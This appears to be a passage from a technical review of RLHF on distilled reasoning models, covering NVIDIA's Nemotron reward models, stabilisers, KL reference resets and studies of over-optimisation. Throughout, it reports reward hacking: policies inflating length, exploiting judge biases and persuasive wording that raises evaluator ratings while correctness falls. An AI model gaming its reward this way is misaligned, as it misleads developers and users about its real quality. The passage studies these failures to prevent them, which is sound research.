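The judge in those science runs gave high scores to answers that merely claimed to be complete, so it was partly at fault. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (December 2025), Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA take this view of RLHF in general. They trace collapse mainly to noisy scores on responses unlike the reward model's training data. If this is the main cause, a distilled model needs a better reward model, and averaging the distilled model's weights before RLHF is unnecessary.

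### NVIDIA's reward model and prompts

The main policies were Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. NVIDIA had fine-tuned them on long reasoning traces from a teacher model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, so they count as distilled reasoning models. RLHF followed directly, with no merging.

NVIDIA trained the reward model from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, on 82,000 pairs of responses. About 46,000 pairs came from two public collections of human judgments, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. For other pairs, NVIDIA took the good response from a weaker model and the bad one from a stronger model. To get the bad response, the team had the stronger model answer a version of the prompt rewritten to be slightly off topic. This produced a fluent, well-formatted answer to the wrong question, so the reward model could not learn to just pick the more polished response. Asking the stronger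 model directly for subtle mistakes did not work.

During RLHF, the reward model scored only the final answer, and it usually gave low scores to reasoning that hit the length limit unfinished. Wang and colleagues attribute these low scores to the reward model never having trained on unfinished traces. The low scores were useful here, but nothing guarantees that unfamiliar text will get them. Another reward model might give a high score to a long, confident fragment.

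The team also drew its prompts only from the reward model's preference data, because prompts from elsewhere often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. It removed mathematics and competitive programming, where a program can check answers more reliably than a reward model can. In early experiments, keeping the mathematics prompts lowered AIME 2025 accuracy by 2 per cent. The team gives no comparable figure for prompts from outside the preference data, although their effect matters more to its explanation of collapse. Even with filtered prompts, the policy can still produce responses unlike those the reward model was trained on.

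### Reward models from 7 to 72 billion parameters

Wang and colleagues trained reward models of several sizes and used each in the same RLHF recipe to measure how much the reward model matters. The policy was AceReason-Nemotron-7B, an earlier NVIDIA model trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, first on mathematics and then on code. It appears to have started as DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. If so, it was a distilled reasoning model, but its earlier reinforcement learning may have made it more stable than a newly distilled one.

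The table gives the reward models' scores on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. "Hard chat" is the subset of deliberately difficult conversational pairs.

| Reward model built from | RewardBench | Hard chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 92.0 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 93.2 | 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 93.6 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 95.2 | 89.7 |
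| WorldPM-72B | 94.1 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking off | 91.7 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking on | 46.4 | 46.3 |

The 72-billion reward model is only three points more accurate than the 7-billion one, but it makes about 40 per cent fewer errors. The difference was much clearer in RLHF. With the 7-billion model, the policy raised its reward by writing longer answers, and its Arena-Hard score dropped substantially under style control. With the 72-billion model, response length stayed stable and the style-controlled score was the highest of all the sizes. Accuracy on AIME 2025 was also about 3 points higher than with the smallest model, while results on code differed by less than a point.

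This is the best evidence for NVIDIA's view, because the policy and the recipe stayed the same. It also agrees with Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that larger proxy reward models delay over-optimisation. But "noisy" may be the wrong word, because the growth in length and the drop under style control both look like bias. Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of responses, whereas a preference for length pushes every batch in the same direction.

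This failure also differs from the one ByteDance reported. In the NVIDIA runs, responses grew longer and training became unusable after hundreds of steps, whereas ByteDance's responses shrank within the first few steps, before the policy had much time to find exploits. A poor reward model could cause either failure, depending on which responses it scores highly, but evidence about the slow failure doesn't establish what caused the fast one.

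WorldPM-72B had already been trained on about 15 million preference pairs. It was ahead early in reward model training, but the plain 72-billion-parameter model overtook it. More general preference data therefore didn't help here.

The Qwen3 results suggest that reasoning models make poor scorers, but the headline score of 46.4 overstates the problem. Random guessing would score about 50, so the result suggests a badly matched set-up more than poor judgment. This kind of reward model turns the network's final internal state into a single number without first writing out any reasoning, so thinking mode cannot help. With thinking off, the same model scored only 1.5 points below the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen3's training focused on mathematics and code at the expense of general preferences.

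Even a modest handicap could matter for the ByteDance result. Zheng and colleagues saw the reward hockey stick when they had built both the policy and the reward model from the distilled model. If distilled models make unreliable scorers, the reward model may have caused some of the early fall in reward. Testing it on held-out preference pairs would be easy, though a good result would not fully rule it out as a cause. Wang and colleagues found that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually trained poor policies, but that the model with the highest score did not always train the best one.

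### Three ways to stabilise a run

With the 7-billion reward model, RLHF tended to collapse early. NVIDIA used three techniques to keep it going.

The first is a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. The second is a sequence-level loss, which gives every response the same total weight. It replaces the token-level loss in NVIDIA's standard recipe, which weights every token equally and so lets long responses dominate the update. When a reward model gives higher rewards to longer responses, those responses are also likely to have positive advantages, so a token-level update mostly reinforces writing long responses.

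The Ling Team reached the opposite conclusion in its work on Ring-lite. It attributed instability to sequence-level averaging and gave all tokens equal weight. But its rewards were verifiable, so they had no bias towards long responses for this weighting to amplify. The better loss may depend on whether the reward has such a bias.

The third technique bounds the rewards. Bradley–Terry scores have no upper or lower limit, so one freak score can dominate a group. NVIDIA standardises each score within its group and then applies the hyperbolic tangent, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1:

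$$\tilde r_i = \tanh\!\left(\frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}\right).$$

Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a prompt. Seven score close to 2, and the reward model mistakenly gives the eighth a 10. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2.65.

| Score | Standardised | After tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | −0.45 | −0.42 |
| 1.9 | −0.42 | −0.39 |
| 2.0 (three responses) | −0.38 | −0.36 |
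| 2.1 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| 2.2 | −0.30 | −0.29 |
| 10.0 | +2.64 | +0.99 |

Standardising already limits the damage an outlier can do. In a group of eight, no standardised score can exceed $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$, so a score of 10,000 would do hardly more harm than a score of 10. The hyperbolic tangent cuts the outlier's influence by a further 63 per cent and barely changes the other values.

However, bounding doesn't undo the outlier's effect on the rest of the group. Without the outlier, the response that scored 2.2 would have had an advantage of +1.67. With it, that response gets −0.29, so training still discourages the best of the ordinary answers and encourages the one that the reward model misjudged. GRPO normally standardises rewards itself, and if it does so again after the tangent is applied, the outlier's advantage returns to 2.64. With a lone outlier, bounding therefore helps only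 if the bounded values are used directly as the advantages.

### What the stabilisers achieved

Wang and colleagues report two sets of runs. AceReason is the 7-billion-parameter policy from the comparison of reward model sizes, and the 8B student is the model immediately after distillation. "Best step" is when the best checkpoint before collapse occurred, so it only roughly indicates how long each run remained usable.

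| Policy and reward model | Stabilisers | Best step | Arena-Hard | Style-controlled | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceReason, 7B reward model | KL penalty | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| AceReason, 7B reward model | KL penalty, sequence-level loss | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| AceReason, 7B reward model | All three | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |
| 8B student, 72B reward model | All three | 500 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 73.8 |
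| 8B student, 72B reward model | None | 600 | 91.0 | 89.4 | 75.0 |

NVIDIA credits all three techniques with extending stable training from 350 steps to 950. But every run with the small reward model already had the KL penalty, so the gain came from the other two. The sequence-level loss added 200 steps, and bounding added another 400. NVIDIA also says that a KL penalty helps when a run collapses early, but no run in the table could test this.

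Only the sequence-level loss clearly improved the answers, raising the style-controlled Arena-Hard score by 3.6 points and AIME accuracy slightly. Bounding raised the plain Arena-Hard score by two points but lowered the style-controlled score by 0.8 points and AIME accuracy by two. The gap between the plain and style-controlled scores, which is due to style, grew from 2.1 points to 5.0. This would be expected if the reward model's main fault is bias, because bounding removes the extreme scores that might have ended the run and gives the policy 400 more steps to learn what the reward model wrongly rewards. With one run per setting, the smaller differences could be chance, but a developer who judged bounding by the number of stable steps would have missed a possible decline in answer quality.

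The stabilisers did not help with the 72-billion-parameter reward model. The run without them scored slightly higher on nearly every test, and Wang and colleagues advise using them only when training shows signs of instability. But the two sets of runs also used different policies, so the table alone can't show that the larger reward model made the stabilisers unnecessary. Training the 8B student with the small reward model would help separate the effect of the reward model from that of the policy.

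NVIDIA's final recipe ran for about 800 steps on freshly distilled models, with no KL penalty and no merging. RLHF straight after distillation therefore doesn't always collapse, which counts against the strongest version of ByteDance's claim. But this result doesn't show that the reward model kept training stable, because other differences could explain it. NVIDIA used GRPO, which has no critic whose errors could harm the policy, and made only one pass over the data in each of its two fine-tuning stages. Its distilled models may also have been less specialised than ByteDance's.

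### Reward models that reason before judging

One response to these problems is to use a larger reward model. NVIDIA's next models instead used a generative reward model, which is a language model that writes out an assessment before giving its scores. *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites earlier work in which generative reward models generalised better than Bradley–Terry models and reduced reward hacking.

NVIDIA trained its judge from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, a large reasoning model. The judge reads a conversation and two candidate responses, discusses their strengths and weaknesses, and gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It then gives a ranking from 1 (the first response is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to train the judge to match known ratings. The judge lost one point for each point of error in the scores or ranking, and 10 points for breaking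 the required format. For example, if the correct scores were 4 and 2 with a ranking of 2, scores of 4 and 3 with a ranking of 3 earned −2. NVIDIA also trained on each pair in both orders so that the judge would not favour whichever response came first.

A reasoning model can score poorly when it has to produce a number immediately but well when it can reason first, which resolves the apparent conflict with Qwen3's poor RewardBench scores. Reasoning isn't always an advantage, though. In the story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, judges that gave only a verdict usually trained better-rated policies than judges that reasoned first.

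Comparing every pair in a group of 16 responses would take 120 comparisons, so NVIDIA arranged the responses in a circle and compared each with its two neighbours, which takes only 16. Each response came first in one comparison and second in the other, to offset any bias towards one position. A response's reward is the average of its scores from the two comparisons.

If the two scores in a comparison are equal, the software uses the ranking to separate them, adding 3.5 minus the ranking to the first score and subtracting the same amount from the second. If both responses score 4 and the ranking is 2, their scores become 5.5 and 2.5. Two responses that score 4 and 3 keep those scores, so the tie ends with a gap three times as wide. A small change in the judge's output can therefore cause a large change in reward.

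This was the reward under which Nemotron 3 Nano's reasoning traces grew. NVIDIA does not regard the growth as reward hacking, because a longer trace could not influence the judge directly. Its remedy was a reward for being shorter than the rest of the group:

$$w_i = 1 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}, \qquad R_i = R_i^{\text{base}} + 0.5\,(w_i - \bar w).$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the length of a trace and $\bar w$ is the group's average weight. A second term of the same form covers the length of the final answer. For four traces of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, the weights are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, and the adjustments are +0.22, +0.09, −0.03 and −0.28. The adjustments add up to zero, so the group's average reward doesn't change.

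The length term for the trace always gives the shortest trace half a point more than the longest, even if they differ by only ten tokens. Together, the terms for the trace and the answer can outweigh almost one point of helpfulness on the five-point scale. To avoid rewarding responses that are short but bad, NVIDIA gave a further half-point bonus for the shortest trace, and another for the shortest answer, only if the response's base reward was at or above the 80th percentile of its group. Verbosity fell by 30 per cent during training, with no loss of accuracy.

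In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the length adjustments but returned to comparing all 120 pairs to get a cleaner signal. Their policy was a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, also fine-tuned on stronger models' reasoning. They report that RLHF with the generative reward model had a negligible effect on instruction following. In the first Nemotron-Cascade, RLHF had cut the 8B student's IFEval score by about 20 points. Wang and colleagues blamed the drop partly on a reward model that rewarded pleasing answers over strict compliance.

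The generative reward model may be partly responsible, but much else had changed. RLHF lasted about 30 steps instead of 800 and used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.03, thirty times the one in the earlier stabiliser runs. Yang and colleagues also trained only in thinking mode, because mixing in prompts with thinking turned off badly damaged instruction following. The earlier team had found that an even mixture of the two modes gave the best results on chat, mathematics and code. The first report had also concluded that a strong reward model made a KL penalty unnecessary. Yang and colleagues used one to protect skills in other domains, which a reward model for chat does not measure even if its scores are accurate.

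### Combining reward models with verifiers

Programs can check some properties of a response even when they can't judge its overall quality. Wang and colleagues first trained instruction following with a program alone and found that general answer quality fell. A badly written summary earned full reward as long as it stayed under the requested 300 words. For their thinking-only models, they then combined the two kinds of reward:

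$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma(z) & \text{if the response obeys the instructions,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $z$ is the reward model's score, standardised within the group, and the logistic function $\sigma$ keeps its contribution between 0 and 1. A response that follows the instructions gets a reward of 1.5 if its score is average, 1.73 if it is one standard deviation above average, and 1.27 if it is one below. A response that doesn't follow them gets 0. The reward model can therefore only rank responses that the program has accepted, and its mistakes cannot lift a rejected response above an accepted one. The 14-billion model's IFEval score rose from 56.2 to 81.3 in this stage, while its Arena-Hard score fell by about three points.

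Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also combine verifiers with a generative reward model. They found that verifiers were the most resistant to reward hacking, followed by a generative reward model that could consult a correct answer, and then by one that compared responses with the best of several samples from the SFT model. This order suggests that resistance depends on what the judge can compare a response against, as well as on the judge's size or ability to reason.

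Like NVIDIA, they avoid using a reward model alone to decide whether a mathematical answer is correct, but they choose prompts differently. They select prompts that are difficult for the policy, which they consider less open to reward hacking, and they put mathematics and code early in RLHF, with verifiers for those tasks. NVIDIA removed both from RLHF because that stage had only a reward model.

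### The policy cliff

So far the reward models have had large faults, such as a preference for length, but very small faults may also matter. Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that when two or more choices are equally good under a reward, an arbitrarily small change to the reward can abruptly change the optimal policy.

Xu treats the text so far as a state and the next token as an action. Each token can earn a reward, and Xu discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma < 1$ per token. The theorems require compact state and action sets and continuous rewards. Language models meet these conditions because their vocabulary is finite and their responses have a maximum length.

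If no token's reward changes by more than $\delta$, no choice's optimal value changes by more than $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The policy can still jump, because it depends on which choice has the highest value. The optimal policy changes continuously if there is a single best token at every point and this remains true for all nearby rewards, but it may not if there are ties. Suppose two replies both score 1.000 and the policy chooses between them evenly. Raising one score to 1.001 makes that reply the only optimal choice, so its probability jumps from 0.5 to 1. If the policy chooses evenly among $m$ tied replies, $(m-1)/m$ of the probability can move at once.

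An entropy bonus removes the jump. If $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, the total probability that moves is at most

$$\frac{\delta}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}.$$

In the example, a bonus of $\alpha = 0.1$ would raise the favoured reply's probability only from 0.5 to 0.5025. The general guarantee is much weaker for long text. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the bound for the same change in reward is 5, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 1.

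A KL penalty smooths the optimum in a similar way, although the optimal policy still changes steeply with the reward when $\beta$ is small. Strictly speaking, the cliff therefore exists only when both terms are absent. NVIDIA's recipe for the 72-billion-parameter reward model sets both coefficients to zero, yet its training was stable. The theorem describes the best possible policy, whereas NVIDIA stopped after a few hundred updates, so this result doesn't contradict it. But the result does show that the theorem alone isn't enough to predict whether a particular run will collapse. Xu acknowledges that the analysis leaves out the training process and has had no systematic empirical test.

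The theory's other main result is that when a reward ignores something users care about, a policy can be optimal under that reward even though users would prefer another. Xu calls such a policy a "clever slacker". One of the examples is an RLHF experiment in which human evaluators thought a model had improved by 9.4 points while its correctness fell by 1.8. This is good evidence that the reward was misspecified, but not that the policy jumped, because a slow drift towards persuasive wording could have produced the same two numbers.

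Xu's own experiment comes closer to testing abruptness. Xu trained a vision-language model with separate reward models for safety, human values and general quality. Slightly changing only the safety reward model shifted results across a range of safety and values benchmarks, as did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data. Xu doesn't quantify the change to the reward model, and without repeat runs under identical conditions, some of the difference could be ordinary variation between runs.

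The theory may be most useful for understanding the length of reasoning traces. When a reward model scores only the final answer, every trace that leads to the same answer gets the same score, so ties are common. Minor features of the set-up, such as the length limit, the weighting of the loss or a small length bonus, can then determine how long the model reasons. NVIDIA's results fit this pattern. It scored only final answers for both Nemotron-Cascade and Nemotron 3 Nano, but traces became shorter in Nemotron-Cascade, where unfinished responses scored badly, and longer in Nemotron 3 Nano until NVIDIA added its length adjustment. The two projects differed in many other ways, so a fairer test would train the same distilled model twice with the same reward model and change only the length limit.

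## The dispute over keeping, moving or dropping the reference model

A faulty reward does less damage if the policy can't move far enough to exploit it. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, but it also limits what the policy can learn, and developers who train distilled reasoning models disagree about whether to keep it. NVIDIA kept a very weak penalty and reset the reference to more recent copies of the policy during training, while Skywork dropped the penalty when training Skywork-OR1. Both used verifiable rewards. RLHF developers usually keep a stronger penalty and a fixed reference because their rewards are easier to exploit.

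### Moving the reference forward

In *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA trained DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following. NVIDIA used a KL coefficient of 0.0001, a tenth of the value DeepSeek used in R1's first reinforcement learning stage.

NVIDIA's researchers noticed that the penalty came to dominate the objective as the policy moved away from its starting point, which shrank the updates. In response, they did what they call a hard reset whenever validation scores fell sharply or stopped rising. They made a recent copy of the policy the new reference, which brings the penalty back to about zero, and cleared the optimiser's running averages of past gradients. Training went through eight runs.

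| Run | What changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens | Responses shortened, then grew as scores rose; scores fell near the end |
| 2 | Hard reset, same settings | Scores rose again while length stayed steady |
| 3 | Instruction-following problems added | Length suddenly jumped |
| 4 and 5 | Penalty for responses that didn't end properly | Length fell a little; scores levelled off |
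| 6 and 7 | 32 responses per prompt instead of 16, and two hard resets | Scores and length rose again |
| 8 | Limit of 16,000 tokens, back to 16 responses | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger gains elsewhere |

The final model beat the original by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming, 54.8 on logic puzzles, 25.1 in science and 18.1 in instruction following. NVIDIA's detailed results give slightly higher figures for mathematics, science and instruction following. The logic figure overstates the gain in reasoning, because the original model often failed even easy arithmetic puzzles by putting its answers in the wrong format, which training quickly fixed. The validation set overlapped with the final tests, so NVIDIA timed its resets partly by the scores it later reported.

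It isn't clear how much the resets contributed. When NVIDIA continued Run 1 without one, the score on Codeforces, a programming benchmark, dropped sharply, so something about the reset helped. But clearing the optimiser alone may have been enough, since old gradient averages can keep pushing the weights in a bad direction. NVIDIA reports no run that reset only the reference or only the optimiser, and two of the later resets came in runs where it also doubled the number of responses per prompt.

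The evidence for the penalty itself comes from a separate comparison, in which GRPO lost entropy quickly without a penalty and more slowly with a coefficient of 0.0001. NVIDIA also argues that a distilled model might need the penalty even when other models don't, because it already writes coherent reasoning traces and that starting behaviour is worth protecting. Most of the researchers who had dropped the penalty were training pretrained models, which have few reasoning habits to lose.

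### Dropping the penalty

The best evidence against the penalty also comes from a distilled model. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with verifiable rewards in two stages. The first stage used a limit of 8,000 tokens, a KL coefficient of 0.001 and the original distilled model as the reference. For the second stage, they raised the limit to 16,000 tokens and compared two runs from the same checkpoint, one with the same penalty and one without.

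With the penalty, the policy's divergence from the original model fell rapidly towards zero, meaning the second stage was undoing the first stage's changes. The AIME 2024 score then improved little. He et al. concluded that the penalty was holding the model back and left it out of every stage for their released models. The 7-billion-parameter model's average on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench rose from 43.6 to 57.5, and the 32-billion-parameter model's rose from 57.8 to 72.8.

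Another of their experiments provides stronger evidence. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model for 2,700 steps with neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus, and it reached 69.2 on AIME 2024, compared with the 55.5 DeepSeek had reported for the same model before reinforcement learning. This shows that a distilled model trained with verifiable rewards can keep improving over a long training run without a penalty for moving away from its starting point.

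The two-stage comparison doesn't explain why the penalty pulled the policy back towards the reference model in the second stage, after the policy had moved away under the same penalty in the first. The length limit may be part of the reason. In a similar run, the 8,000-token limit initially cut off about 40 per cent of responses, which received no reward, so the policy could gain reward just by writing less. Doubling the limit removed much of this pressure, and the penalty could then pull the policy back towards the original model's longer responses.

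The penalty's effective weight may also have been higher than its coefficient. The published formula applies the penalty to every prompt in the batch, but applies the reward only to prompts whose responses earned different rewards. If all the responses earn the same reward on half the prompts, the penalty's weight relative to the reward doubles.

### How far the two results conflict

A coefficient of 0.001 looks too small to stop a model from learning. In their survey of post-training, Wang and colleagues give the push that the penalty adds to each sampled token as

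$$\beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1\right).$$

On average over the tokens the policy might sample, this penalty moves each token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) in proportion to $\beta(\pi_{\text{ref}} - \pi)$. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.1, the push is $0.4\beta$. Supervised fine-tuning on the reference model's own outputs would push in the same direction with a weight of 1 instead of $\beta$. A penalty with $\beta = 0.001$ therefore amounts to distilling the original model into the policy again with a weight of 0.001.

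The penalty can still matter because it keeps pulling the model towards the reference model. The gradients from the reward partly cancel, since the advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, and they shrink as the model learns the problems. Optimisers such as the one NVIDIA used also rescale the gradient, so a small gradient from the penalty can produce a substantial update once the reward gradients have shrunk.

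Both teams therefore made much the same observation, that a fixed reference eventually holds a distilled model back. He et al. used a penalty ten times stronger than NVIDIA's and never moved the reference, so their result doesn't show that NVIDIA's recipe would have failed. For R1, DeepSeek combined the stronger penalty with a moving reference.

The teams disagree about whether training without a penalty is harmful, and their different update schedules could explain why. NVIDIA made four updates on each batch of samples, so the later updates used stale data. When He and colleagues made two or four updates per batch without any entropy control, the model lost most of its entropy within a few steps. With one update per batch, entropy fell slowly and the final scores were higher. The penalty may have helped NVIDIA mainly by offsetting the effects of stale samples, which would fit Shah and colleagues'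 earlier finding that a KL penalty can stabilise asynchronous training. A long run of NVIDIA's recipe with one update per batch and no penalty would test this explanation.

### What a reset gives up

Resets weaken the guarantee that the penalty was meant to provide. After each one, the penalty measures distance from the latest reference and ignores how far that reference has already moved. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work out the consequence for the case where every round of training reaches its optimum. Each round multiplies the previous probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so after $k$ rounds

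$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. This is the optimum for a single round with a penalty of $\beta/k$. Four rounds at 0.5 end in the same place as one round at 0.125.

In the earlier example of a prompt with two answers, the restraint disappears quickly. The original model gives the first answer a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, the second answer scores one point more, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

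| Round | Probability of the second answer | KL from the current reference | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.451 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.858 | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 0.978 | 0.09 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 0.997 | 0.01 | 2.28 |

The training log would normally record only the KL from the current reference, which falls almost to zero. A developer watching that curve might think the policy had settled close to a safe reference, when it had almost completely stopped giving the original model's preferred answer. Also recording the divergence from the original model would reveal this.

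Suppose the second answer is an exploit that the reward model wrongly prefers. A fixed reference would limit it to 45 per cent of responses, but with three resets it comes to dominate. Even small errors build up. If the exploit scores only 0.1 too high, each round multiplies its odds by $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$, and after eleven rounds it is as likely as the better answer. Once an exploit is common in the reference, it also becomes harder to remove, because the policy is penalised for moving away from it.

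NVIDIA's resets gave up little restraint because the KL penalty was already very weak. At $\beta = 0.0001$, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of a correct answer worth one point by $e^{10{,}000}$ before normalisation, so the penalty left the optimum practically unrestrained from the start. The limited size and number of the updates kept the policy near the original model. Since the rewards were verifiable, a policy that moved far from that model was still mostly rewarded for correct answers. The validation tests that triggered the resets were also hard to exploit. In RLHF, the validation score may come from a judge with the same flaws as the reward model, and a developer could then reset the reference model to a policy that had already learned an exploit.

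However, resets have worked well with learned rewards in some experiments. Ackermann and colleagues trained four small models, none of them a distilled reasoning model, to summarise Reddit posts. They compared resetting the reference every 200 steps with a tuned penalty for moving away from a fixed reference. They scored each method by the percentage of its summaries that a larger reward model, used as the gold measure, preferred to a human-written one.

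| Policy | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5 | 82.0 |

NVIDIA's explanation that resets stop the penalty from dominating can't fully account for these gains. If it could, a weaker penalty from the start should have worked just as well as resets, but none of the fixed penalties that Ackermann and colleagues tried on Pythia 1B did. Lowering the penalty step by step to follow the $\beta/k$ rule helped, but less than resets did. In one comparison, a fixed penalty of 0.06 and a penalty of 0.3 with resets reached similar proxy rewards after 1,200 steps, but the gold reward was much higher with resets.

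Their own explanation is that each new round began from a policy whose outputs the reward model could judge fairly well. The gradient norm spiked after every reset and fell once the reward had levelled off. As it fell, small random changes to the weights affected the reward less, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current outputs. For this to work, training must continue well past the point where the reward stops rising, so resets need many more updates. NVIDIA also reset after scores had levelled off, but it did so after sharp falls too, when the policy may have been in a poor state.

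A second set of experiments suggests that resets are safest when the reward model is accurate. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to follow general instructions, using three different reward models in separate runs. With the most accurate one, resets raised the win rate from 38.5 to 42.4 per cent. With the other two, they lowered it from 27.6 to 27.1 per cent and from 25.1 to 22.3 per cent. Three runs can't establish a pattern, but the formula would lead us to expect this result, since repeated rounds amplify whatever the reward model prefers.

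### Keeping the penalty when the reward can be hacked

The usual reason for the penalty in RLHF, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors. The over-optimisation law also supports this reason. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that policies performed worse on complex reasoning when they exploited R1's helpfulness reward model.

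Ackermann and colleagues tested the penalty with two kinds of reward by training small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one version, a program checked the final answer. In the other, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters scored the solution from 1 to 5, given the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

| Training | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
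|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty of 0.05 | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the program, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about eight points and barely changed the larger model's. With the judge, the larger model collapsed without a penalty, becoming far worse than before training, but improved by 18 points with one. So the same penalty can limit a model's gains when the reward is reliable and prevent collapse when it is unreliable. This would explain why developers who use different rewards reach opposite conclusions about the penalty. The evidence from the smaller model is weaker because its 3.5-point gain with the judge is about as large as the variation between repeat runs.

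Gradient regularisation did best in all four columns without tying the policy to any reference. It penalises steep gradients, which steers training away from weights where a small change would alter the reward sharply. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits often occur at such weights. For example, a change in formatting might raise the judge's score without improving the answer. The method could still fail if a reward model is consistently wrong across a wide range of similar answers, because the reward would be flat there too. The comparison also slightly favours gradient regularisation, since Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune the KL penalty for these experiments and used a higher learning rate with gradient regularisation.

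Two other sets of experiments support keeping some penalty when the reward is unreliable. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) searched penalty coefficients from 0 to 0.2, including 0, with a learned reward model and selected 0.01 for one small model and 0.1 for another.

The closest test on a distilled model is in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026). The researchers trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with rewards based on the model's confidence in its own answers. These rewards are easy to exploit because a model can become more confident without being right more often. Training collapsed, and a KL penalty of 0.005 moderately reduced the collapse. NVIDIA trained the same distilled model with a very different reward, and the confidence-based rewards weren't preference rewards either.

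The penalties in these experiments differ by a factor of up to several thousand.

| Experiment | Reward | KL coefficient | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Up RL* | Verifiable | 0.0001 | Reset when scores fell or stalled |
| He and colleagues | Verifiable | 0.001 | Fixed |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, first stage | Mostly verifiable | 0.001 | Replaced every 400 steps |
| Ackermann and colleagues, mathematics | Program or language-model judge | 0.05 | Fixed |
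| Ackermann and colleagues, summaries | Learned reward model | 0.2 to 0.4 | Reset every 200 steps |

These coefficients aren't all on the same scale. Ordinary GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, so a coefficient has roughly the same effect whatever reward is used. Ackermann and colleagues used a variant that skips this division, so the penalty's effect depends on how widely the reward model's scores vary. NVIDIA's and Skywork's coefficients are easier to compare, since both teams standardised rewards and used the same KL formula in the loss. But neither team's result is much evidence about whether a penalty of 0.05 would help a distilled model in RLHF.

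NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade runs used distilled models and learned rewards, but they did not separate the effect of the penalty from that of the other stabilisers. Nobody appears to have compared a fixed reference, a moving reference and no reference using the same distilled model and learned reward.

### The claim that conservative training makes hacking worse

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, published in June 2026, Sahoo and colleagues ask whether more cautious training before reinforcement learning makes reward hacking worse. They first trained Qwen3-14B directly on preference pairs, without reinforcement learning, with $\beta$ set to 0.31, 1.00 or 2.38. Higher values are more conservative.

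They then trained each version with reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems. Three small reward models, trained on general preference data, supplied the proxy reward. The true reward was the share of problems with the correct final answer, which they measured but didn't use for training. They define the Goodhart gap at step $t$ as

$$G(t) = \frac{p(t)}{|p(0)|+\varepsilon} - \frac{a(t)}{|a(0)|+\varepsilon},$$

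where $p$ is the average proxy reward, $a$ is the accuracy and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A positive gap means that the proxy has risen more than accuracy, relative to where each started. The damage from hacking is the area under the positive part of the curve,

$$\int_0^T \max\big(G(t), 0\big)\, dt.$$

A gap of 0.5 that lasts for 100 steps adds 50 to the area, and stretches where the gap is negative add nothing. The three areas were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, in order of increasing conservatism. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that conservative training makes a model easier to hack.

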